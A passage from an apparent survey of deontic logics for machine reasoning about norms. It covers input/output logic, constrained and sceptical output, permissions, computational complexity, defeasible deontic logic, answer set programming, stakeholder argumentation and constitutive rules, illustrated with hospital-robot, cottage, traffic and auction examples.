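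Parent and van der Torre derive (a, x ∧ y), rather than (a, y), from (a, x) and (a ∧ x, y). They must also give up WO, which would derive (a, y) from (a, x ∧ y) and restore the original problem. Without WO, the robot ought to return to its dock and unlock its drawers, but nothing follows about unlocking them elsewhere. This seems the better rule for a machine that acts on each obligation separately.

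### The cottage with a dog

None of the four operations deals properly with violations. Makinson and van der Torre show this with an example adapted from Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot. One rule bans both fences and dogs at a cottage. The other requires any owner who keeps a dog to put up a fence and a warning sign. With f for the fence, d for the dog and w for the sign, the norms are:

N = {(⊤, ¬(f ∨ d)), (d, f ∧ w)}

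The owner has a dog, so the input is d. The second norm yields f and w, which is right. The first norm yields ¬d, which is no help to an owner who cannot get rid of the dog. It also yields ¬f, by a derivation that uses only two rules:

1. (⊤, ¬(f ∨ d)): the first norm.
2. (⊤, ¬f), from 1 by WO.
3. (d, ¬f), from 2 by SI.

The owner ought to have a fence and ought not to have one. The AND rule combines these two obligations into a contradiction, and the WO (weakening the output) rule then makes every statement obligatory.

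Dropping SI would stop the general ban from carrying over into the situation where the owner has already broken it, but Makinson and van der Torre reject this as heavy-handed. Li, Yu and van der Torre explain why in *Rational Monotony in Input/Output Logic*, using a norm against killing. Without SI, the norm no longer yields an obligation not to kill when the input is that the sky is cloudy.

Makinson and van der Torre instead remove norms until the output is consistent with the facts, a technique they adapt from the logic of belief change. The maxfamily is the collection of all the largest subsets of N whose output is consistent with the input. "Largest" here means that adding back any other norm would destroy the consistency. The outfamily is the collection of outputs that these subsets produce. For the cottage with a dog, using out1, there are four subsets to check:

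- Both norms: the output is contradictory.
- Only (⊤, ¬(f ∨ d)): the output includes ¬d, which contradicts the input.
- Only (d, f ∧ w): the output is f ∧ w, which is consistent with d.
- No norms: the output is consistent, but the subset is not one of the largest.

The maxfamily therefore has a single member, {(d, f ∧ w)}, and the outfamily has only Cn(f ∧ w), so the owner ought to put up a fence and a sign. The same method gives the expected answer in Chisholm's example: the man who stays at home ought not to say that he is coming. It also removes the pragmatic oddity from the hospital example, because a robot in the ward at night keeps only the duty to sound the warning.

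Hansen and van der Torre apply the method to repeated violations. For example, you ought to keep your promise, you ought to apologise if you break it, and you ought to be ashamed if you break it and do not apologise. If you have neither kept your promise nor apologised, only the duty to be ashamed remains.

An agent deciding what to do next can use this answer, but a monitor cannot, because the answer omits the obligations that the agent has broken. For example, the constrained output alone does not show that the owner was wrong to get a dog. Parent (2026), in *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics*, traces this objection to Prakken and Sergot, who raised it in 1996 against other logics in which a violated obligation disappears. A program can still detect violations by checking each norm separately, since a norm is violated when its body is true and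 its head is false.

### How the wording of a norm changes the output

In 2003 Makinson and van der Torre published their own doubts about constrained output. The most serious is that the result depends on how the drafter divides up the norms. Suppose the cottage regulations split the first norm into two, (⊤, ¬f) and (⊤, ¬d). Most readers would say that the rules have not changed, but the ban on fences can now survive when the ban on dogs is removed. The maxfamily for the input d therefore has two members, {(⊤, ¬f)} and {(d, f ∧ w)}. The first member forbids a fence and the second requires one, so the owner has a clear duty to build a fence only if the drafter wrote the first norm as a single rule.

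Splitting a norm can also help. If the regulations contain only the first norm, (⊤, ¬(f ∨ d)), and the owner has a dog, the maxfamily contains only the empty set. The owner then has no duties left and may also put up a fence, although having a dog does not excuse the fence. If the norm is split in two, the ban on fences remains. Makinson and van der Torre consider splitting every norm automatically before computing the output, but comment that this "looks suspiciously like hacking". Automatic splitting would also cause the ambiguity in the version with two norms. An engineer who encodes a real regulation therefore has to decide which requirements should lapse together when one is violated, and the regulation's text may not make this clear.

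Another of their doubts is about conflicts between the output and the facts. If the second norm becomes (d, w), so that a dog requires only a sign, the unconstrained output is ¬f, ¬d and w. This output is consistent in itself and conflicts only with the fact that there is a dog. Removing the first norm makes sense if the owner cannot part with the dog, but if the owner could give it away tomorrow, the duty not to have a dog is still useful guidance. The logic therefore needs information about which facts are fixed, as the conditional obligations of the previous section did.

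### Sceptical and credulous output

When the outfamily has several members, a program must combine them into one answer. Sceptical output keeps only what all the members share, while credulous output includes everything that appears in at least one. For the cottage with the split norm, credulous output includes both ¬f and f ∧ w. Sceptical output includes only ¬f ∨ w and its consequences, so the owner must put up a sign if there is a fence, but has no duty either to build a fence or to do without one.

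The robot's conflict at two in the morning works the same way. Steen's formulation allows constraints other than the input, so the hospital can add the fact that the robot cannot deliver the medicine without entering the ward. The night ban and the delivery duty then belong to different members of the maxfamily. Under credulous output, the robot must both stay out and deliver. Under sceptical output, it must either stay out or deliver, which still forbids entering the ward for any other purpose, but neither output determines which duty matters more.

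Sceptical output can also lose obligations that nobody disputes. Makinson and van der Torre give an abstract example, which we can read as a guest list. If Alice is invited, Bob ought to be invited; if Bob is invited, Carol ought to be invited; and if Carol is invited, Alice ought not to be invited. Alice has already been invited. With out3, removing any one of the three norms restores consistency, so the maxfamily has three members. The member without the first norm produces no obligations, because Alice's invitation triggers neither of the remaining norms. Sceptical output is therefore empty and omits even the obligation to invite Bob.

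Li and colleagues object to both sceptical and credulous output with a variant of Chisholm's example. Jones ought to help his neighbours, he ought to tell them that he is coming, and if he does not help, he ought not to tell them. The second norm is unconditional in this variant. If Jones does not help, he has no duties under sceptical output, and under credulous output he ought both to tell them and not to tell them. Li and colleagues think it obvious that he ought not to tell them.

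Li and colleagues replace SI with a weaker rule. An obligation that holds in condition a carries over to the more specific condition a ∧ b only if the norms do not already forbid a ∧ b in condition a. Since the norms forbid staying at home, the general duty to tell the neighbours does not carry over to the case where Jones stays at home, and only the duty not to tell them remains. But the rule removes too many obligations. If Jones also ought to pay his taxes, their definition makes this duty lapse too when he stays at home, although it has nothing to do with his neighbours. Constrained output keeps the duty, because paying taxes is consistent with every other choice.

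Their logic also deliberately leaves exceptions aside. If the rules ban fences but require one beside a cliff, a cottage beside a cliff produces a contradiction. Constrained output avoids the contradiction, but its sceptical version yields no obligation about the fence, whereas a reader would conclude that the cottage needs one. A pair (a, x) cannot record that the cliff is an exception to the ban while the dog is a violation of it.

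### Permissions

Input/output logic gives exact definitions of the weak and strong permissions described earlier. An action x is weakly permitted in condition a, or negatively permitted in Makinson and van der Torre's terms, if (a, ¬x) is not in the output of N. This permission can lapse as an agent learns more. A robot that does not know the time has negative permission to be in the ward, but loses it when it learns that it is night. An agent that treats missing information as permission may therefore break a norm without noticing.

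For strong permission, the hospital keeps a second list, P, of explicit permissions. Makinson and van der Torre ask what follows from these. Under their forward permission, which Hansen and van der Torre call static, we add one permission from P to N as if it were an obligation, and everything in the resulting output is permitted. We add only one at a time because permissions do not always combine. For example, the hospital can permit the robot to occupy lift A and permit it to occupy lift B without permitting it to occupy both at once.

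Backward permission, also called dynamic, limits what a rule-maker can prohibit later. An action x is permitted in this sense under condition a if adding the prohibition (a, ¬x) to N would forbid something that an explicit permission allows in some possible situation. In the story of the king who permitted hunting on Saturdays, the minister's ban for the whole week is (⊤, ¬Hunt). SI derives (Saturday, ¬Hunt) from it, which conflicts with the king's permission, so the minister may not issue the ban. A ban on Sunday hunting would be acceptable. Legislators can use backward permission to check a draft, whereas forward permission helps a citizen or a robot judge a particular action. *Obligations and permissions on selfextensional logics* (2024) extends all three definitions beyond classical logic.

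The emergency permission (Emergency, InWard) is harder to handle. During a night emergency, adding it to the night ban produces both InWard and ¬InWard. The unconstrained output then contains every statement, so the robot has forward permission to do anything. Hansen and van der Torre suggest using constrained output in the definitions instead. The credulous version permits the robot to enter the ward, but the sceptical version does not, because one member of the maxfamily contains only the ban. The permission does not lift the ban in either version, since nothing ranks the permission above the ban.

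### Computing the output

For the four unconstrained operations, deciding whether a statement belongs to the output is coNP-complete, which makes it as hard as testing whether a formula is a tautology. If a statement is not in the output, there is always a short proof of this that a computer can check quickly, but every known algorithm for deciding membership takes exponential time in the worst case. Xin Sun and Livio Robaldo proved coNP-completeness for out1, out2 and out4 in 2017, and Ciabattoni and Rozplokhas (2023) proved it for out3 in *Streamlining Input/Output Logics with Sequent Calculi*.

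The five derivation rules are a poor basis for a program, because a pair gives little indication of which other pairs it came from. Ciabattoni and Rozplokhas devised sequent calculi, systems of rules that a program can apply backwards from the desired conclusion, removing one norm at each step. From these they obtain a direct test. For out2, divide the norms into those assumed to apply and those assumed not to. The statement x is in the output if, for every such division, either the input shows that one of the norms assumed not to apply has a true body, or the heads of the norms assumed to apply entail x. (The heads of all the norms together must also entail x.)

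In the example of the robot with the ambiguous alert, the norms are (a, x), (b, x) and (x, z) and the input is a ∨ b. The robot must return to its dock (x), because x is among the heads in every division where either of the first two norms is assumed to apply, and assuming that neither applies contradicts a ∨ b. To test whether it must also unlock the drawers (z), we can assume that the first two norms apply and the third does not. The input does not show that x is true, and x does not entail z, so this one division is the core of a short proof that unlocking the drawers is not obligatory under out2.

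Ciabattoni and Rozplokhas also translate each question into a single propositional formula of manageable size. A SAT solver, which searches for truth values that make a formula true, can then answer the question. Their proofs reintroduce possible worlds in a limited role. Input worlds represent the actual situation, and an output world represents the ideal one, in which the agent meets every obligation in force.

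Constrained output is harder because a program must search subsets of norms and test each one for consistency. Sun and Robaldo placed both the sceptical and the credulous version at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Problems at that level are believed to remain hard even for a machine that could solve any SAT problem in one step.

Earlier programs could only check whether a particular statement was in the output, and only for unconstrained operations. Steen points out that an agent using such a program in a new situation would have to guess its obligations one by one and might miss an important one. His reasoner, *rio*, computes a finite list of statements from which the whole output follows. For out1, it uses a SAT solver to check whether the input entails the body of each norm. For out3, it adds the resulting heads to the input and repeats until no further norms apply. For out2,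 it finds the minimal groups of norms where the input guarantees that at least one body is true, and outputs the disjunction of each group's heads. For out4, it first adds each norm to the input as a material conditional and then proceeds as for out2.

In one of Steen's examples, anyone who parks ought to get a ticket or a fine, and ought to pay in either case. If someone has parked, *rio* uses out4 to derive the obligations to get a ticket or a fine and to pay. For constrained output, it starts with all the norms and removes them one at a time until the output is consistent. The number of SAT calls this takes can grow exponentially with the number of norms. The paper's procedure also keeps some subsets of norms that are not among the largest. Programmers who copy it need to discard these subsets, or sceptical output may lose obligations.

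Steen's largest test has nine norms, two of them identical. It concerns a judgment of 5 May 2020 in which Germany's Federal Constitutional Court refused to follow the European Court of Justice. The European court had approved a European Central Bank bond-buying programme. The German court held that this ruling was methodologically unsound, exceeded the European court's powers and did not bind Germany. Steen encoded the duty to follow the European court, the duty not to follow a ruling that exceeds its powers, and each court's view of the method.

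Without constraints, *rio* returned a contradiction. With constraints, it returned three maximal sets of norms, one matching the European court's position and two matching the German court's. Sceptical output implied only that the German court must follow the ruling if the ruling is methodologically sound, and the courts disagree about whether it is. When Steen ranked one court's view of the method above the other's, the output matched the position of the court he had ranked higher. The results showed that the case depends on which view of the method is accepted, and the user had to make that choice.

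These examples show that the method works on small problems, but they give little evidence of how well it would work on a full legal code. Steen leaves a wider evaluation to future work because there are few benchmarks and no comparable systems. *rio* also accepts only propositional norms, so a rule about every patient needs a separate copy for each one. It cannot yet reason with DAPRECO, a knowledge base that encodes much of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, because DAPRECO uses a first-order version of the logic, which can refer to people and things in general.

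## Exceptions, priorities and competing authorities

Constrained output drops norms until the rest are consistent with the facts, whether a dropped norm has been violated or an exception to it applies. Defeasible deontic logic, answer set programming and formal argumentation can distinguish the two cases. They also let an engineer state which norm prevails in a conflict, so someone has to decide how to rank the norms.

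### Defeasible deontic logic

A theory in defeasible deontic logic can contain five kinds of component:

- Facts, which describe the situation.
- Strict rules (→), whose conclusions follow without exception.
- Defeasible rules (⇒), whose conclusions stand unless something defeats them.
- Defeaters (⇝), which can block an obligation but cannot create one.
- A superiority relation (>), which records which of two conflicting rules is stronger.

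Governatori and colleagues use a traffic example to show why defeaters are useful. U-turns at traffic lights are banned, but a sign reads "U-turn permitted". If an engineer encodes the sign as an obligation and ranks it above the ban, every driver who sees it has to turn round. A defeater lifts the ban without requiring anyone to turn round. A permissive rule, written ⇒ with the subscript P, works in much the same way and can also list several permissions in order of preference.

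Traffic law also supplies an example with an exception. In Neufeld (2022), *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, drivers may not proceed at a red light but may turn right if it is safe, and moving within a metre of another object counts as unsafe. A simplified encoding is:

- s1: WithinOneMetre → Unsafe
- r1: Red ⇒ O ¬Proceed
- r2: Red, RightTurn ⇒ P Proceed
- r3: Unsafe ⇒ O ¬Proceed
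- r2 > r1 and r3 > r2

To derive an obligation, the program looks for an obligation rule whose conditions hold. It then lists the rules for the opposite conclusion, including permissions and defeaters, and discards those whose conditions fail. It derives the obligation only if each remaining rule is defeated by a stronger rule that also applies. Only an obligation rule can defeat a permission or a defeater.

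Suppose a car is waiting to turn right at a red light and nothing is near it. The facts are Red and RightTurn.

1. The program tries to derive O ¬Proceed. Rule r1 applies because the light is red.
2. Rule r2 supports the opposite conclusion, and it applies too.
3. Only r3 is stronger than r2, but nothing shows that the turn is unsafe, so r3 does not apply. The attempt fails.
4. The program tries to derive P Proceed. Rule r2 applies, and it is stronger than r1, the only applicable rule against it. The driver has a strong permission to turn.

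If a cyclist comes within a metre of the car, s1 yields Unsafe. Rule r3 now applies and defeats r2, so the driver must wait.

If nobody had ranked r1 and r2, the permission and the ban would block each other, so the driver would have only a weak permission to turn. A weak permission would not trigger a rule that depends on an explicit one.

### Compensation chains

The symbol ⊗, which earlier joined the night ban to the duty to sound a warning, can link any number of obligations. Governatori and colleagues give the example of a customer who must pay an invoice within seven days, failing which he must pay 5% interest, failing which he must pay 10%:

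Invoice ⇒ O PayWithin7Days ⊗ Pay5%Interest ⊗ Pay10%Interest

The program derives an obligation in the chain only if all the earlier obligations are in force and the customer has met none of them. A customer who misses the first two payments but pays the total with 10% interest still complies, like the robot that sounds its warning.

Requiring earlier obligations to be in force distinguishes exceptions from violations. Suppose the vendor already owes the customer the same amount, and a stronger rule permits the customer not to pay. The program then does not derive the obligation to pay, so the customer owes no interest either. A customer who fails to pay without that permission is still under the obligation, and a monitor can record the breach.

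This version of the logic has no deadlines. It treats a duty as unfulfilled unless the facts show that the customer has fulfilled it, so it would already derive both interest payments the day after the invoice. An engineer has to supply the timing separately.

Permissions can also form chains. Nobody can violate a permission, so the program moves to the next one when an obligation rules out the first. Governatori and colleagues imagine an Italian public employer that may depart from equal treatment to hire a disabled man or, as a second choice, a non-disabled woman. If the man has been convicted of belonging to a mafia organisation and the law bars people with that conviction from public employment, the second permission takes effect.

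### The cost of computing the conclusions

Governatori and colleagues prove that a program can compute all the obligations and permissions that a theory supports, and all those it refutes, in time O(S), where S is the number of occurrences of literals in the theory plus the number of rules. A literal is a simple statement or its negation. Doubling the size of the theory therefore at most roughly doubles the time. This is because the algorithm deletes a literal from the rules once it has settled it, and each occurrence can be deleted only once.

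The theorem covers finite propositional theories whose rules contain only literals, some marked as obligatory or permitted. The paper leaves out strict rules for simplicity. S does not count the entries in the superiority relation, which can greatly outnumber the rules if an engineer ranks many pairs of them. Neufeld cites the linear-time result for a version with strict rules and constitutive norms, for which there is a theorem prover called SPINdle.

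This takes much less computing time than input/output logic, where every known algorithm can take exponential time, partly because its language is less expressive. Neither rules nor facts can contain "or", so an engineer cannot tell the program that the hospital robot has received an alert that means either a fire or a power cut. The program therefore cannot derive that the robot must return to its dock, even though it must do so in both cases.

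### Where rankings come from

Lawyers have three traditional principles for ranking norms. *Lex superior* prefers the norm from the higher authority, *lex specialis* the more specific norm, and *lex posterior* the more recent one. In *Detection and Resolution of Normative Conflicts in Multi-agent Systems*, Santos, Zahn and colleagues (2018) found that most methods for resolving conflicts between norms set some order of priority, often using these principles.

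Specificity settles the traffic example, because r2 applies only at red lights and r1 applies at all lights. But neither of the hospital's rules is more specific than the other, because the night ban also covers nights without emergencies and the emergency permission also covers daytime emergencies. The hospital would have to look at who issued each rule, or when. These principles can also give different answers, for example when an old statute conflicts with a recent local regulation.

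The alternative to ranking is to change one of the norms. The hospital could rewrite the night ban so that it applies only when there is no emergency, but it would have to edit the ban again for each new exception. Santos and colleagues conclude that no single method is best. The choice depends, among other things, on how expressive the norms have to be and whether the conflict must be resolved before the agents start work or while they are running.

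### Answer set programming

In answer set programming, an engineer writes rules and a solver returns answer sets, which are consistent sets of statements that satisfy the rules and contain nothing the rules do not support. Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023), in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, encode norms as weak constraints, which an answer set may violate with a penalty. Each constraint has a weight and a level. The solver first minimises the total weight of the violations at the highest level, and uses each lower level only to choose among answer sets that tie at the levels above it.

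All their encodings share a common core. For each action, the solver guesses whether it is obligatory, whether it is forbidden and whether the agent performs it. Hard constraints rule out any answer set in which an action is both obligatory and forbidden, or in which the agent omits an obligatory action or performs a forbidden one. At level 1, each obligation or prohibition costs one point, so the solver does not add any without a reason. Norms provide the reasons. The duty to mail a letter in Ross's example is:

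`:~ -O(mail). [1:2]`

This adds a penalty of 1 at level 2 to any answer set in which mailing the letter is not obligatory. The solver returns two answer sets. In both, mailing is obligatory and burning is not, so the unwanted duty to mail or burn the letter does not arise. They differ only in whether the agent burns the letter, and a further constraint can state that nobody can both mail and burn it.

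The levels determine which duty prevails when two conflict. In one example, a parent has promised to meet a friend for dinner, but her child needs to go to hospital. The duty to the child has level 3 and the promise has level 2, and a hard constraint rules out doing both. In the only optimal answer set, she must help the child.

Hatschka and colleagues list Chisholm's example without working through it, but their general patterns are enough to encode it:

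- `:~ -O(help). [1:2]`
- `:~ Do(help), -O(tell). [1:2]`
- `:~ -Do(help), -F(tell). [1:2]`

If the man has not yet decided, then in the best answer set he goes to help and tells his neighbours, and both are obligatory. If the program contains the fact that he stays at home, the third constraint forbids him to tell them. The result is consistent and the advice is sensible. However, the core excludes every answer set in which the agent omits an obligatory action, so the duty to help disappears and only the cost at level 2 shows that he violated anything.

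They do work through one contrary-to-duty example, in which cottages may not have fences, any fence must be white, and an exception allows a fence by the sea. For a cottage by the sea with a fence, the solver correctly derives no duty to make the fence white, but only if the engineer writes the seaside exception into both the ban and the rule about white fences. A compensation chain needs the exception only once, because the duty to have a white fence comes into force only when someone has violated the ban.

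Weights allow trade-offs that a superiority relation between pairs of rules cannot express. If three minor duties together matter as much as one major duty, an engineer can put all four at the same level and give each minor duty a weight of 1 and the major duty a weight of 3.

The encoding leaves some problems open. Every obligation has a level and a weight, so the method cannot represent two duties as incomparable. The engineer must also work out which actions exclude one another. Duties to maintain a condition are awkward to encode. For example, "See to it that the child stays dry" may require keeping the child indoors when rain is coming. The programs can also become large. When Hatschka and colleagues attached their encoding to a learning agent, even simple bans needed many weak constraints.

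### Norms from several stakeholders

A device in someone's home may be subject to norms from its owners, its manufacturer and the law, and there may be no agreed ranking of these norms. *Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2018) proposes an advisory program for such devices. The program combines each stakeholder's norms with observations to build arguments, then works out which arguments attack one another.

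In their example, a smart home that monitors air quality detects marijuana smoke in a teenager's room, in a place where possessing the drug is illegal. The house can do nothing, alert the parents, or alert the police as well. There are five arguments:

- A, from the parents: smoking marijuana is bad behaviour, parents should be alerted to bad behaviour, and once they have been alerted, the police should not be. This promotes health, responsibility and autonomy.
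- B, from the law: a minor who smokes marijuana is behaving illegally, and the police should be alerted to illegal behaviour. This promotes health and legality.
- C, from the manufacturer: the company should do good to its customers, so the house should not report them to the police unless the law requires it. This promotes the good of consumers and privacy.
- D, from the child: smoking for a medical purpose does not count as illegal.
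- E, from the sensors: the smoking is recreational.

A and B attack each other because they have opposite conclusions about the police, and the same is true of B and C. D instead attacks the step in B from the child's smoking to the behaviour being illegal, without disputing that the child is smoking. E attacks the assumption in D that the purpose is medical.

The program looks for preferred extensions. A preferred extension is a set of arguments that contains no internal attacks, counterattacks every argument that attacks one of its members, and cannot be enlarged without losing one of these properties. There are two, {B, E} and {A, C, E}, so the arguments alone do not determine whether to call the police.

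Liao and colleagues then rank the values, from highest to lowest, as legality, responsibility, privacy, autonomy, the good of consumers and health. They also need a principle for comparing sets of values. Under this ranking, the democratic principle makes one set at least as good as another if its highest value ranks at least as high as the other's highest value. The set {B, E} is better because it promotes legality, so the house alerts the police. The elitist principle compares the sets' lowest values instead. Both sets include health, the lowest value in the ranking, so they tie.

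If responsibility ranked above legality, the democratic principle would instead select {A, C, E}, and the house would not call the police. The sensor reading also matters, because without E the child's argument is unattacked and defeats B, which leaves {A, C, D} as the only preferred extension.

Liao and colleagues suggest that users could rank the values for a device that is not safety-critical, and expect certification authorities to specify values and priorities when they approve a system for sale. They acknowledge that they have not settled how to choose the ranking. They also leave open how to keep the process fair, because a stakeholder who submits norms after seeing everyone else's may have an advantage.

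### Ranking stakeholders by context

*The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023) drops the fixed order of values because the stakeholders may never agree on one. The revised program first checks whether the stakeholders' separate conclusions conflict. If they do, it pools their arguments. If the conflict remains, it pools their norms, so that one argument can use rules from several stakeholders. It applies rules that rank the stakeholders in particular contexts only if pooling the norms also fails to resolve the conflict.

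In one example, a smart speaker collects data and detects a serious danger to society. The user's norms require it to protect privacy and to report such dangers. The manufacturer wants it to collect data without permission when there is a danger, and the law requires the device to comply with it. Pooling the arguments from all three leaves two options, either to collect data and report the danger or to protect privacy.

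When the norms are pooled, the manufacturer's norm that a company registered in Norway counts as doing business there combines with the legal requirement that such businesses comply with the General Data Protection Regulation. This produces a new argument and brings the number of options to three. The program then ranks the law above the manufacturer because the speaker collects data, and above the user because there is a danger. This leaves one option, in which the speaker complies with the law and the regulation and reports the danger, even though doing so overrides the duty to protect privacy.

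It is odd for a device to comply with a data protection regulation while setting privacy aside. This happens because all the stakeholders share a list of incompatible statements, in which protecting privacy conflicts with complying with the law but not with complying with the regulation. The result therefore depends on who wrote that list as well as on the ranking.

Ranking by context is also open to abuse, since a stakeholder could describe the situation in whatever way triggers a ranking in its favour. To prevent this, the program settles disputes about how to classify the situation before the ranking takes effect.

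### Seeing why a norm gave way

| Scheme | What someone must rank | What shows that a norm gave way |
|---|---|---|
| Defeasible deontic logic | Pairs of conflicting rules | The opposing rule that blocked it |
| Answer set programming | Every obligation, by level and weight | A cost attached to the answer set |
| Argumentation | Values, or stakeholders in a given context | The accepted arguments that attack it, and the ranking |

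In the traffic example, a driver can see that the permission to turn right overrode the ban because someone ranked it higher. The total penalty of an answer set is less informative. To explain why the parent no longer has to meet her friend, someone would have to compare the best answer set with those the solver rejected.

*Building Jiminy Cricket* argues that a formal proof may satisfy a regulator but does not explain a decision to ordinary people. Its program instead presents a decision as a dialogue. The police should be alerted because B is accepted, and B is accepted because its attackers are rejected. The child's argument fails because the sensors indicate recreational use, a reason the family can understand and dispute. The parents' argument is said to fail because B attacks it, but the parents could equally say that their argument attacks B. Their argument actually fails because legality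 ranks above their values, so the explanation has to include that ranking and the principle for comparing sets. The program's explanation of the smart-home decision names the principle but leaves out the ranking. The explanations in *The Jiminy Advisor* do cite the rules that ranked the stakeholders.

### Priorities written in advance

All these schemes rely on people to foresee conflicts, and priorities that suit the expected cases may be wrong for a new one. Liao and colleagues accept that their program handles only the kinds of situation that the stakeholders predicted. They argue that people also sometimes discover only afterwards that they acted wrongly, and that no law covers every danger. Legal practitioners interpret the law and legislators amend it, and engineers can likewise amend a device's norms offline.

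This is a good reply the second time a situation arises, but not the first. A judge can interpret a law to fit the case, while the device has to act on the norms it already has. It therefore matters whether the program can recognise that a priority is missing. The Jiminy program returns several conflicting options, which a device could refer to a person.

Defeasible deontic logic is riskier in this respect. Suppose the hospital encodes the delivery duty as a duty to enter the ward and does not rank it against the night ban. At night, the duty and the ban block each other, so the robot has weak permission to enter the ward for any purpose. An engineer could add a check that alerts the supervisor to unranked conflicts. With weak constraints, a missing ranking is harder to find. Every obligation already has a level and a weight, so unless the penalties tie, the solver resolves the new conflict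 using numbers chosen for other cases.

Exceptions are also laborious to write. Alcaraz notes that engineers often have to write norms by hand, and that identifying the reasons that suspend a norm or bring it back into force can be even harder. The thesis proposes an algorithm that extracts these reasons from data. This would save work, but exceptions learned from past decisions may not fit a new kind of case.

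## Constitutive rules, roles and institutions

Many of the norms described so far apply to things that exist only because of other rules. A customer can owe interest on an invoice only if some rule makes a document an invoice. Such a rule is a constitutive norm, and the philosopher John Searle gave it the form most logicians now use, "X counts as Y in context C". For example, a certain arrangement of the pieces counts as checkmate in chess, and raising a hand counts as making a bid in an auction.

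Searle distinguishes brute facts, which anyone can observe in the physical world, from institutional facts, which have no meaning outside their institution. If Ana raises her hand at a fish auction, her raised hand is a brute fact, and her bid for a crate of hake is an institutional fact. People can change what something counts as without changing anything physical. *Norms in MAS* (Balke, da Costa Pereira et al., 2013) gives the example of money. Centuries ago, only coins of certain metals counted as money. Later, the promissory notes of certain individuals did too, and now most money is data in a computer.

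Counting as something is different from causing it. In an example from Herzig, Lorini and Troquard's *A dynamic logic of institutional actions*, Jack shoots Joe. The shooting causes Joe's death under any legal system, but whether the killing counts as murder depends on the law. One institutional act can also count as another. For example, checkmating an opponent counts as winning the game.

An agent cannot violate a constitutive norm. If raising a hand counts as a bid and Ana waves a newspaper instead, she breaks no rule, but she has not made a bid. The distinction between constitutive and regulative norms matters in an inference program because a constitutive norm yields another fact, while a regulative norm yields a duty that the agent may fail to meet. Some philosophers nevertheless argue that all rules are constitutive, or that the distinction is only a matter of wording.

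### Institutional power

Ana can make a bid because the auction's rules give her gesture that effect. Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot formalised this idea in 1996 under the name of institutionalised power. Governatori and Rotolo, in *A Defeasible Logic of Institutional Agency*, explain the notation. Eᵢ A means that agent i brings it about that A, Dₛ A means that institution s recognises A, and A ⇒ₛ B means that A counts as B in s. If i is Ana and s is the auction, her power to bid is:

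Eᵢ HandUp ⇒ₛ Eᵢ Bid

When Ana raises her hand, Dₛ Eᵢ Bid follows in the logic, which means the auction recognises that she has made a bid. An institution can recognise something that is physically false, as when a registry lists a living man as dead.

Institutional power differs from both practical ability and permission. A tourist at a fish auction can raise a hand, but if only registered buyers have the power to bid, the gesture does not count as a bid. A registered buyer whom the auction house has forbidden to bid on her own fish may still have the power to do so, in which case her bid is valid but violates a norm.

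Herzig and colleagues include the agent's role in their definition of power. An agent in role r has the power to do α by doing β if doing β in that role counts as doing α. A priest, for instance, can marry a couple by performing certain gestures at a wedding. Holding a role is itself an institutional fact, so physical actions can't change it directly. Someone has to perform an act that counts as an appointment or a dismissal. Their logic assumes a single institution whose counts-as rules never change.

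In Jones and Sergot's logic, Dₛ obeys the axioms K and D of standard deontic logic and also permits weakening, so if the auction recognises that Ana has made a bid, it recognises that she has made a bid or drunk some water. This inference is harmless if Dₛ covers everything that is true as far as the auction is concerned. Governatori and Rotolo reserve Dₛ for facts that the institution creates, and therefore reject it.

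They agree with Jones and Sergot that counts-as rules have exceptions. Raising a hand may count as a bid, but not if the person is also scratching her head. They therefore write the rule as a defeasible one:

RaisesHand, AuctionBegun ⇒c Bids

The subscript c marks a counts-as rule. An engineer can add the exception for head-scratching as a defeater, like the one that lifted the ban on U-turns.

### From institutional facts to duties

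Constitutive norms become useful for governing conduct when regulative norms use their conclusions as conditions. In Neufeld's traffic example, turning right counts as proceeding, so a ban on proceeding at a red light applies to a driver who is turning right. An institutional concept can also reduce the number of rules needed. If there are three ways to conclude a sale and a sale creates four duties, seven rules are enough, whereas linking each way directly to each duty takes twelve.

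Sun and van der Torre's *Combining Constitutive and Regulative Norms in Input/Output Logic* compares three ways of connecting the two sets of norms. It uses the version of input/output logic without weakening, in which a duty that depends on fulfilling an earlier duty appears only in combination with the earlier one.

Ana's auction shows how the methods differ. The facts are that the auction is open, Ana raises her hand and the auctioneer's hammer falls. The constitutive norms are:

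- (Open ∧ HandUp, Bid): in an open auction, a raised hand counts as a bid.
- (Bid ∧ Hammer, Sale): the fall of the hammer after a bid counts as a sale.
- (Pay, Own): paying counts as becoming the owner.

The regulative norms are:

- (Sale, Pay): after a sale, the buyer must pay.
- (Hammer, Record): when the hammer falls, the clerk must record the time.
- (Own, Remove): an owner must remove the fish from the hall.

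All three methods first apply the constitutive norms to the facts, which yields Bid and then Sale. They differ in what the regulative norms receive as input.

| Method | Input to the regulative norms | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| Simple-minded | Bid and Sale only | Pay |
| Throughput | Bid, Sale and the original facts | Pay; Record |
| Reusable throughput | As above, plus duties and what fulfilling them would count as | Pay; Record; Pay ∧ Remove |

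The simple-minded method omits the clerk's duty, which the throughput method includes, because the duty depends on the fall of the hammer, a brute fact, and the simple-minded method passes only institutional facts to the regulative norms. Reusable throughput also feeds the duty to pay back into the constitutive norms, where paying counts as becoming the owner, and ownership triggers the duty to remove the fish. Ana therefore has a duty to pay and remove the fish, but no separate duty to remove fish she has not paid for.

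Sun and van der Torre consider the simple-minded method the safest because an ordinary description may not hold legally. For example, a bicycle is a vehicle in everyday speech but may not count as one under a traffic law, so an engineer who uses throughput has to introduce a separate term for legal vehicles. Throughput still seems better to them for many common examples, and they recommend reusable throughput when the combined system must chain duties in the same way as each of its parts.

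They also label each duty with the institutional facts it depends on, so Ana's duty to pay carries the label Bid ∧ Sale. If she objects, she can argue either that no sale took place or that the sale does not oblige her to pay. But their rules have no exceptions, so if Ana raises her hand to scratch her head, the program still derives a bid unless an engineer adds priorities or writes the exception into the condition.

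### A grammar for institutional rules

The auction norms above come already divided into conditions and conclusions, but real institutions publish sentences. In 1995 the political scientists Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom proposed a grammar for such sentences, with five components: attributes (who the statement applies to), a deontic word such as "must" or "may", an aim (the action), conditions, and an "or else" that gives the consequence of non-compliance. Frantz (2025), in *IG Parser*, describes software for a later version, Institutional Grammar 2.0, which also marks the objects of the action. One of his examples is a rule that an officer who observes or learns of a violation must fine the violator and report him to the authority:

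| Component | Content |
|---|---|
| Attributes | Officer |
| Deontic | Must |
| Aim | Fine and report |
| Direct object | Violator |
| Indirect object | Authority |
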